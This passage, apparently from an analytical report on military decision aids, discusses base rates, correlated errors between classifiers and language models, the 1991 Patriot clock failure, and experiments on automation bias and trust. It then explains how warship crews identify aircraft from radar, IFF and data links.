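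Adding a second classifier can make alerts much more reliable. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, its errors are independent, and the crew acts only when both give an alert. Both would flag about 90 of the 100 hostile tracks and 250 of the harmless ones, so 27 percent of joint alerts would be correct. Requiring an alert from a third such classifier would raise this to 87 percent, but 14 of the 100 hostile tracks would then be missed.

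### When two systems share the same mistake

Now suppose the second classifier is a copy of the first, or was trained on the same images and makes the same errors. It gives an alert for the same 95 hostile tracks and the same 4,995 harmless ones. Agreement between the two adds no information, so the alerts are still right only 2 percent of the time. But the operator sees two systems agreeing, as before, and can't tell from the screen whether their errors are independent.

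Even a modest overlap in false alarms makes joint alerts much less reliable. If the second classifier automatically repeats one in five of the first one's false alarms and is otherwise independent, the share of joint alerts that are correct falls from 27 percent to 7 percent.

If two radios fail independently, each on 1 percent of missions, both fail on 1 mission in 10,000. If a tenth of each radio's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply, both fail on about 1 mission in 1,000. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which a single fault or piece of bad data causes several apparently independent systems to fail or give wrong results at the same time. A second radio of the same model on the same power supply therefore gives much less protection than the first calculation suggests.

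Systems can repeat the same error when they share data, software or networks. If one ship mistakenly labels an aircraft hostile and sends the label over a data link, every ship that receives it may show the same label. A commander who checks with three of those ships may then get three reports that all rest on the first ship's mistake. On a fused map like Maven's, two layers that seem to agree may draw on the same database.

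In 1979, US missile warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began steps to retaliate. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, attributes the alert to data from a training tape entering the system just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. More screens would not have protected anyone who relied on the same data.

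Some of the best recent measurements of shared error come from language models, because researchers can put the same questions to many of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, models choosing at random would agree a third of the time, but two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, agreed 97 percent of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, models with the same basic architecture, and more accurate models. When two of the best models are both wrong, comparing their answers is therefore less likely to reveal the error.

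*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested the common remedy of asking several models and taking the majority answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one. For comparison, if 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

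Neither study used military tasks, and multiple-choice questions themselves make agreement more likely because they offer few wrong answers. Still, a headquarters should not count agreement among three language models as three pieces of evidence. A pilot's sighting of an aircraft is a better check on a radar track than a second program reading the same radar, because eyesight and radar share fewer causes of error.

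### Choosing between false alarms and misses

Most detection software calculates a score for each object and issues an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, developers need better data or a better model.

Suppose the crew raises the threshold of the first classifier until its false-alarm rate falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and its hit rate drops from 95 to 80 percent as a result. About 14 percent of its alerts are now right, instead of 2, but it misses 20 of the 100 hostile tracks instead of 5. Whether this is an improvement depends on what each mistake costs. An alert is worth giving when

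probability of a threat > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If missing a threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should give an alert whenever the probability of a threat reaches 1 percent. That threshold may be reasonable when the alert only prompts an operator to look more closely. If the alert leads straight to firing, a false alarm may destroy an airliner, so the threshold has to be far higher. Designers therefore need to set a separate threshold for each use.

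Rules for combining systems work like thresholds too. Using the same 100,000 tracks:

| The crew responds when | Hostile tracks caught, of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier gives an alert | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Either of two independent classifiers does | Nearly 100 | 9,740 | 1% |
| Both of two independent classifiers do | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| Both do, but one copies the other | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

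A console that passes on every aid's alarms follows the "either" rule, whether or not anyone chose that rule. With ten such classifiers, 40 percent of harmless tracks would set off at least one alert. Each maker may have set a threshold that made sense for its own product, perhaps a low one because a miss would look worse than a false alarm, without considering the other nine. Frequent false alarms also affect how people respond to the next alert.

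### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

Adjusting a detection threshold doesn't help when a system is searching for the threat in the wrong place. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that the strike also wounded 97 people and that no Patriot air defense missile was fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to a rounding error.

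The Patriot radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected something that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object would be next. The radar then looked only inside the range gate, a small area around that position. If it found an object there, it confirmed the object as a Scud and tracked it.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on, as a whole number. For the prediction, it had to convert that number into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal: the digits run 0.000110011001100... without end. The computer could keep only 24 bits, so the converted time was short by about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths, and

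3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds = 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances correspond to a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the Mach 5 that GAO elsewhere gives for a Scud. Israeli data had shown that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours of operation. Patriot officials said the system could no longer track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, which would happen after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its range gate had shifted by about five times that limit.

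GAO does not describe what the crew saw on their screens, but its account of the range gate suggests why they could not detect the error. The computer used its faulty time to select which radar returns to keep and discarded those that would have shown the missile elsewhere, so the crew had no Scud track to question. The Patriot also had no built-in recorder that might have revealed a growing shift over the previous four days. External recorders existed, but US commanders didn't use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, which is how the Army learned of the problem.

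Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The Patriot office received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long. Army officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail and had not used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

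Six Patriot batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, but this redundancy was limited because any battery with the same software and running time would have had the same rounding error. The designers had expected the Patriot to fight slower Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, so the rounding had seemed harmless.

### How statistical models fail differently

Once engineers had found the Patriot fault, they could calculate its size for any running time, and GAO could check the correction by repeating the key calculations. Engineers can't make such a calculation for a model that learns from examples. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, describes these systems as "trained, not programmed" and says that nobody can reliably predict how they will behave outside their training conditions. ARI also accepts that there is a serious case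 for using them.

Project Maven's software has had trouble with unfamiliar conditions since its first deployment. The team trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, then deployed it in a region that looked different. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the team revised the software six times in about eight days. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes similar trouble in early 2022, when the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and the US military hurried to retrain them with new satellite images.

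The retraining helped, and developers can sometimes adapt such software overnight, which is a real advantage. But the enemy can also change the conditions. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure is a practitioner's estimate, not a test result. CSET also notes that combat data is scarce and that deception can distort it. Developers therefore have the fewest examples of the situations where a model would matter most.

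A small change in the input can also produce a large change in the output, as Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional human rights commission in 2026, Military Times reported. He added that it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards how a complex system reached a recommendation. Maven's early software in Somalia was sensitive to small changes in this way. Manson explained to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it examined each frame of video separately and might detect an object in one frame and not in the next. The marks flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using them. In later work on drone boats, sea spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship. Such errors are harder to predict and plan around than a rounding error that grows by 7 metres an hour.

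Poor calibration is perhaps the most serious of these faults for someone with seconds to decide. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 90 percent confidence should be right about nine times out of ten. The best-known military example of poor calibration is from 2021. An experimental Air Force target-recognition program performed well in perfect conditions, but its performance fell sharply after a "subtle tweak", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021). The program was right 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence, Major General Daniel Simpson said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He said the cause was the wrong training data.

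Confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1 in favour. The real odds were 3 to 1 against, so the program overstated them by a factor of 27. An operator who set it to show only detections above 80 percent confidence would have filtered out few of the mistakes. Fusion software that weights each source by its stated confidence would also have given this program far too much influence.

The Air Force program is five years old and its figures don't describe current software, but newer models have a related weakness. CSET warns that language models can state wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it, so a fluent explanation is not good evidence that an answer is right. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, a general says that AI now produces more possible plans faster, but people still have to check whether each one is viable.

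### Where Maven's 60 percent comes from

Maven's 60 percent recognition rate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, may predate the 2024 Bloomberg report that Military Times cited for it in March 2026. Manson, who works for Bloomberg, told Hendrix that she began writing about the project around 2023, when the XVIII Airborne Corps gave her a demonstration. The analysts in the comparison worked with that corps. The figure is therefore old, and it is weak evidence of how well the software that US forces used against Iran performed.

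Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gave an even older and higher figure of about 80 percent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building, a week into the first combat trials. The difference doesn't mean that the software got worse, because recognising a vehicle in drone video is a different task from recognising a particular kind of vehicle in a satellite image. The percentages mean little unless we know which objects the testers counted.

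The 60 percent figure also can't be used in the base-rate calculation, because it doesn't include a false-alarm rate. A program that finds 60 percent of the tanks might mark nothing else, or it might also mark a thousand farm buildings. The comparison with analysts doesn't show how well the program and the analysts would do together. At least one of them would be right 94 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but cloud and haze spoil the image for both, and somebody would still have to work out which one was right.

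Officials have since published more about speed than about accuracy. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* quotes one who said latency, the delay in producing detections, had improved by 80 percent in a year. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that by 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery for the US government, had set formal criteria for evaluating such models and accredited two, one from its own Maven program. Accreditation should give commanders better information than an old press figure, provided the people who use the software receive the hit and false-alarm rates and the test conditions.

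## How people come to rely too much or too little on automated advice

An operator who knows the error rates of every aid on the console still has to decide whether to act on a particular alert or check it first. There isn't time to check every alert, but errors in the unchecked ones will get through. Psychologists have studied how people make this choice for more than thirty years, but they have rarely tested military crews.

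### Four errors

An air defence operator can misuse an aid in four ways:

- They act on wrong advice. The software labels an airliner hostile, and the operator recommends firing although the aircraft is climbing along a civil air route. Patriot crews made this kind of error in 2003.
- They miss something the aid does not report. The software gives no alert for an approaching missile, and the operator overlooks it although the radar picture shows it.
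- They monitor the aid poorly. A data link stops updating, and the operator goes on using positions that are ten minutes old.
- They reject good advice. The software correctly labels an aircraft friendly, and the operator treats it as hostile.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking other evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or to miss a problem the system did not report, which they call an error of omission. Complacency is monitoring a system poorly because one assumes it is working. Complacency may do no harm for years if the system does not fail in that time.

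Algorithm aversion, the rejection of good automated advice, gets less attention than overreliance but can be just as deadly. Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (2016), give the example of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane that collided in 2002. Automated warnings directed one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew descended, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend too.

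A person can follow wrong advice without being biased. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time and the operator has no other information, following it is the best choice, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. An experiment on automation bias therefore has to give people some evidence against the wrong advice and enough time to examine it.

### Why experience does not cure complacency

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention. In a typical experiment, a participant keeps a cursor on a moving target and manages fuel by hand while software watches the engine gauges. Participants miss many of the software's failures in this setup, but catch most of them when watching the gauges is their only job. They miss failures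 they are able to see because they have moved their attention to the tasks that seem to need it more.

Accepting an aid's advice without checking it is often sensible. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases and each check takes 5 seconds, an operator who checks everything spends about 83 minutes for each error found. When several people are also calling on the radio, checking soon starts to look like a waste of time.

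Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts, including pilots, as well as in beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. One likely reason is that people who practice with a reliable aid mostly see it being right. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second operator does not guarantee a second check.

More accurate aids can make people worse at catching errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The more accurate aid may still be the right one to buy. Suppose one aid is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and its operator catches 80 percent of the errors, so 2 get through. If another aid is wrong in 1 of 100 cases and its operator catches only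 20 percent of the errors, an average of 0.8 get through.

The second aid's advantage depends on it staying accurate. If snow or camouflage raises its error rate to 10 in 100, and its operator still catches only 20 percent of the errors, 8 get through, four times as many as with the worse aid and the more suspicious operator.

### Trusting an alert and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, distinguished compliance, which means acting on an alert, from reliance, which means doing nothing while the alarm is silent. An operator can do a lot of one and little of the other, for example by ignoring most alerts while never looking for threats the alarm has missed. A single level of trust therefore cannot describe how someone should use an alarm.

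The classifier in the earlier base-rate example shows why the two should differ:

| | Alerts that are right | Tracks without an alert that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet sea, 1 track in 1,000 hostile | 2% | About 1 in 19,000 |
| Raid, 1 track in 10 hostile | 68% | About 1 in 170 |

In quiet conditions, the crew can rely almost completely on the absence of an alert from the classifier, but should double-check any alert it gives. A crew that keeps this habit during a raid will trust alerts too little and their absence too much.

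In the simplest version of Meyer's model, each kind of error affects one behaviour. False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond to alarms slowly or stop responding. Misses reduce reliance, because people who have found a problem the aid missed keep checking the raw data themselves. This checking is useful, but it takes attention from other work.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. This may be because false alarms are more noticeable. An operator who responds to one usually finds out within seconds that nothing is wrong, but may never learn about a miss.

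### How one bad aid affects trust in the others

An operator with several aids on one console could learn separately how reliable each one is, which researchers call component-specific trust. With system-wide trust, the operator instead judges all the aids as if they were one system with one level of reliability.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) tested whether people judge automated aids separately or form one overall impression of them. Their 36 participants watched two gauges for faults, with an automated aid for each, while tracking a moving target in a simulated drone flight. The aids differed in reliability, and participants could accept or ignore their advice. Participants combined their experience of both aids into a single impression, so a less reliable aid reduced their trust in a more reliable one.

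*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reviews this research and reports that the aids in the version Keller and Rice published in 2010 were 100, 85 or 75 percent reliable. It also points out two weaknesses. The sample was small and came from one university, and there were only two gauges, so the bad aid made up half the system. Perhaps people would ignore one bad aid among many.

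Two later experiments increased the number of gauges to four. In 2010, Rice and Geels used three perfect aids and one imperfect one. Participants only watched the gauges, and the imperfect aid produced misses instead of false alarms. The imperfect aid still reduced trust in the perfect ones. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2011), Geels, Rice and colleagues used aids that were either 70 or 100 percent reliable and gave participants information and feedback about them. The information and feedback improved overall performance, but participants' rates of agreement with each aid showed that they still treated the aids largely as one system.

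In the eight-gauge experiment in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), one aid was 70 percent reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid produced either false alarms or misses. Either kind of error made people use the perfect aids less, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did. If the same happens on a warship, a manufacturer that sets its alarm threshold too low will make the crew use other manufacturers' products less, as well as its own.

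How far one bad aid changes the use of good ones is less certain than the direction of the effect. Rice and colleagues' summary of these experiments does not give the number of correct recommendations that people ignored. A simple calculation shows what to expect if people just averaged the aids' reliability, with one aid at 70 percent and the rest perfect:

| Number of aids | Average reliability | Good aids underrated by | Bad aid overrated by |
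|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

With eight aids, averaging should barely affect trust in the good ones. The eight-gauge experiment still found an effect, so either it was small but consistent or people give a bad aid more weight than an average would. The last column is at least as worrying for a console with many systems, because an operator who trusts the whole console at 96 percent will believe its worst aid far too often.

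### When spreading distrust makes sense

Rice and colleagues also tested system-wide trust with two online surveys. The first asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Participants then rated, from −3 to +3, their trust in the masks' automation, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video screen. The second asked 120 people about a rental car and its cruise control, backup camera, power steering and brakes. In some cases, the car had a faulty low-fuel light.

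In both surveys, people who read about the fault also trusted the other devices less. The fault accounted for 37 percent of the variation between people's average ratings in the flight survey and 33 percent in the car survey, although those averages include the faulty device. People who said they felt more negatively when automation fails lost more trust. No other measured characteristic predicted a larger loss, including age, income, education and experience with automation, but only about 50 to 60 people in each survey read about a fault, so a weaker connection would have been easy to miss.

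These surveys are weak evidence that people are wrong to distrust a whole system when one part fails. Faulty oxygen masks on a plane are some evidence that the airline maintains it poorly, so it's reasonable to worry a little more about the landing gear. Likewise, if the label on one aircraft is wrong because a data link failed, the operator should doubt every label that came over the link. System-wide distrust is a mistake only when the systems' faults are independent, as they were in the gauge experiments.

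### What gauge tasks can show about combat crews

Unlike the surveys, which recorded only what people said, the gauge experiments measured behavior. They also reproduced an important part of console work, watching several sources at once, in some cases while doing something else. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts are also complacent, so the results are less likely to apply only to students. It would therefore be surprising if military crews were completely immune to complacency.

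But the experiments differ from combat in ways that could make the effect either larger or smaller:

- A 70 percent reliable aid is wrong on nearly one case in three, so participants meet its errors constantly. Crews may go months without seeing an important one.
- The gauges in such tasks look much alike and do similar jobs, which makes it natural to group them. A radar and an IFF set fail in different ways, and an experienced operator may have strong opinions about each.
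- A participant who ignores a correct warning loses a few points. A crew member who does so may lose the ship, which could lead to more checking or simply to more fear.
- Participants worked alone. On a warship, one operator's distrust can spread to the rest of the crew, or someone else can correct it.

Display design also matters. Participants in the gauge experiments saw each aid separately, so they could in principle have learned which one was bad. An operator using a fused map may have to judge the map as a whole. Showing the source and reliability of each mark might help, though Geels and colleagues' participants kept grouping the aids even when they had such information.

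Rice and colleagues ask whether trained operators would respond as their survey participants did. Researchers could test this with a combat crew by reducing the reliability of one aid in a warship simulator and measuring how often the crew ignores correct advice from the others. The gauge experiments are a good reason to run that test, but researchers can't use them to estimate how often a crew would do so.

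### Does time pressure make people more deferential?

The evidence on workload seems contradictory. Pearson and colleagues asked 126 undergraduates, with an average age of 19, to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of earlier roadside bombs and enemy-controlled areas pointed to one route, but an intelligence officer recommended a different one in a 30-second video. Each student chose a route once, online, and then rated the risk, their own workload, and their trust in the map and the officer.

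Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, though the relationship was modest. Workload one standard deviation above average went with trust about a quarter of a standard deviation below average. Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more. But neither workload nor perceived risk significantly affected which route they chose.

The study doesn't show that workload causes distrust. Pearson and colleagues did not vary the amount of work, so the students' distrust of the map may have made the decision harder. The students' answers to the workload questions were also not very consistent with each other, perhaps because one question asked about physical effort in a task that needed only a mouse. The researchers also concede that a map with an obvious best route is not true automation.

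They also cite a 2004 study by Biros, Daly and Gunsch, in which people relied more on automation when their workload was higher. Both findings can be right, because one concerns what people said about the aid and the other what they did. An overworked operator may distrust an aid but use it anyway because there is no time for anything else.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, tested the effect of a time limit. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot about each puzzle. Shaw and Nave had secretly set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and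 the obvious wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked without a time limit, and two-thirds of them had access to the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without a chatbot, even though about half its answers were wrong.

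The 80 percent figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. Without the chatbot, people got 46 percent of the puzzles right. With it, they got 71 percent right when its answers were correct and 32 percent right when its answers were wrong, including puzzles on which they never asked it. The wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Advice that matches a person's own first guess is probably the hardest to resist, because it feels like confirmation.

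In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. Shaw and Nave found:

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Right answers without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Right answers by regular users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
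| Right answers by regular users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Regular users are people who consulted the chatbot at least twice. The time limit did not make participants more likely to follow wrong answers, but it made them less accurate whether the chatbot was right, wrong or absent, partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as an error. People under the limit also followed right answers slightly less often than wrong ones. This suggests that they had lost what little ability they had to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the change could be due to chance.

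Gupta (2026) discusses Shaw and Nave's time-pressure experiment in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article about military AI in Stanford's student newspaper. Gupta claims that the experiment's 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a faulty AI instead of overriding it. The experiment's follow rates don't support this. The odds of following wrong advice were about 2.9 to 1 without the limit and 2.6 to 1 with it.

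Time pressure can also lower how accurate advice must be to be useful. Among regular users, the figures imply that a chatbot would have to be right about 44 percent of the time to beat working without one when there is no time limit, but only about 35 percent of the time with a 30-second limit. This comparison is rough because people chose whether to become regular users, and those who did may differ from everyone else. The thresholds also depend on the puzzles used, which most people get wrong. A trained crew identifying aircraft should do much better without help, so its aids need to be much more accurate.

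Rewards and feedback had a clearer effect than time pressure. In a third experiment with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often, but they still followed most of the wrong advice. Military operators rarely get such quick feedback. A targeting cell may wait days for images of a strike, and if the file on the building was wrong, the images may not show the error.

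### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested AI advice in a task closer to air defence. Their 2024 paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. As Kahn and colleagues describe it, participants used the tail and wing shape of a pictured aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

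After their first answer, participants usually received advice and could then change their minds. The researchers described each adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested. Automation bias also varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI in a way that resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People with more background in AI were better at judging the advice. However, the experiment included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

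In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians. The estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and trust in and knowledge of AI.

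The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 percent after advice from one still in testing, while the civilians changed 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group, so some of what looks like automation bias in this experiment may be ordinary willingness to take advice.

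Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes work with AI, may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent right in practice, while the civilians got 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and the adjustment for practice scores only partly accounts for this. The cadets' figure also rests on just 20 occasions when they followed wrong advice.

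Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials and conclude that training did not reduce algorithm aversion. This result is doubtful because the calculation seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right the first time, received matching advice and had nothing to change. It uses 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 0.44 = 519). Counting rounds with nothing to change as rejections would make aversion look far more common than it was. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures don't have this problem, because a cadet who kept a right answer could not be counted as following wrong advice.

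The task was probably easier than real identification because participants made their own decision before seeing any advice, and so had an answer to defend. On a warship, the label often appears with the aircraft's symbol, before the operator has formed an opinion. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it could not show whether cadets would notice an enemy aircraft when the software gave no warning, or whether they would keep monitoring an aid after six quiet hours on watch.

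The cadets, who were still in training, are the only military participants in these experiments on following advice. Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which US military respondents supported AI but were cautious about how to use and oversee it. But stated attitudes can differ from behaviour, as they did in the convoy study. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and mid-career officers, who are closer to the people on watch in a combat information centre.

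## Identifying aircraft in seconds from radars, transponders and data links

The West Point cadets judged aircraft by the shape of their wings and tails. Air defence crews rarely have an image of the aircraft, especially at night or when it is still tens of kilometres away, so they rely on indirect evidence from several systems, which software combines into one symbol on a screen. In December 2024, much of that evidence failed to reach the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, who fired at two US Navy fighters that were coming back to land.

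### Radar gives a position but not an identity

A radar sends radio pulses and picks up their echoes from objects. The delay gives an object's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing. Software joins successive echoes into a track and calculates the object's speed and heading. None of this shows who owns the object. On radar alone, a fighter flying low toward a ship at 250 metres per second can look much like a cruise missile.

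The software also drops a track if the radar loses the aircraft for long enough. When the aircraft reappears, it may get a new track without the label that an operator gave the old one. Sometimes the crew causes the gap. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that a cruiser shuts down a large part of its radar when a helicopter takes off or lands, to avoid harming the helicopter. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 24 kilometres in two minutes, so after a gap that long the operator can't assume that the nearest new track is the old aircraft.

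### The IFF question and reply

The ship's IFF signal can identify an aircraft as friendly if the aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies automatically, sends back the right code. The current US version of IFF, Mode 5, is encrypted so that only friendly equipment can reply correctly. According to Eyer, the missile system on Gettysburg automatically sends this signal before any launch and blocks the launch if it receives a correct reply.

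The block works only if the reply reaches the ship's missile system. The transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes, or the aircraft's body may shield the antenna during a turn. On the ship, the receiver may fail, or the software may not attach the reply to the right track.

If a reply takes ten seconds to reach the display, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second has moved 2 kilometres since sending it, and the software may attach the reply to a neighbouring aircraft. Replies can also be ambiguous. An aircraft that gives a valid civilian code but no military reply could be an airliner, a friendly fighter with a faulty transponder, or an enemy aircraft using a civilian code as a disguise.

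A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is weaker evidence that it is hostile, and how weak depends on how well the equipment works. Suppose that 95 of 100 contacts near an aircraft carrier are friendly aircraft and 5 are enemy missiles, which never reply:

| Friendly aircraft whose reply doesn't get through | Silent friendly contacts | Silent hostile contacts | Chance that a silent contact is hostile |
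|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9 | 5 | 72% |
| 20% | 19 | 5 | 21% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 5 | 10% |

The screen looks the same in all three cases. A crew that believes its IFF is working well will treat a silent contact as probably hostile. If half the replies are getting lost, about nine in ten silent contacts are friendly, so the crew has to know about the fault to interpret silence correctly.

### What other ships and aircraft can add

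Friendly aircraft can also identify themselves without being asked. A fighter with Link 16, the main data link of US and allied forces, automatically sends its position and identity. These messages are better evidence than a radar track because the aircraft itself measures its position. The ship's crew won't see them if the aircraft isn't transmitting, the network fails or the ship's software doesn't process them. If they arrive late, the reported position may not match the ship's own radar track, and the screen may then show the one aircraft as two close together, one friendly and one unknown.

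Other units' radars can fill gaps in the ship's own coverage. The E-2D Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar aircraft, detects low-flying objects well beyond the ship's horizon. A separate network, Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), lets ships and aircraft share detailed radar measurements, so one ship can track an object that only another can detect. Eyer says that CEC would have identified the fighter independently of every other system. But CEC is less independent if the ship displays its results through the same software as those of the other systems.

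Electronic warfare operators can sometimes recognise an aircraft by the signals from its own radar. This works only while the aircraft's radar is on, and the operator then has to pass the identification to whoever is about to fire.

### Flight profile and the plan for the night

The crew can also judge an aircraft by its speed, height and path, which together make up its flight profile. An object that climbs along a civil air route is probably an airliner. Returning carrier aircraft are supposed to follow agreed routes and procedures, which the Navy calls "return to force", so that ships can recognise them.

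This check depends on the crew knowing the plan and the pilots keeping to it, and Eyer complains that pilots often don't. It is also least reliable when an aircraft is coming in to land, because a fighter approaching a carrier descends and flies toward the ships, much as an attacking missile would. A change of speed or height may show which it is, but a crew with a minute to decide can't always wait for one.

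### From several clues to one symbol
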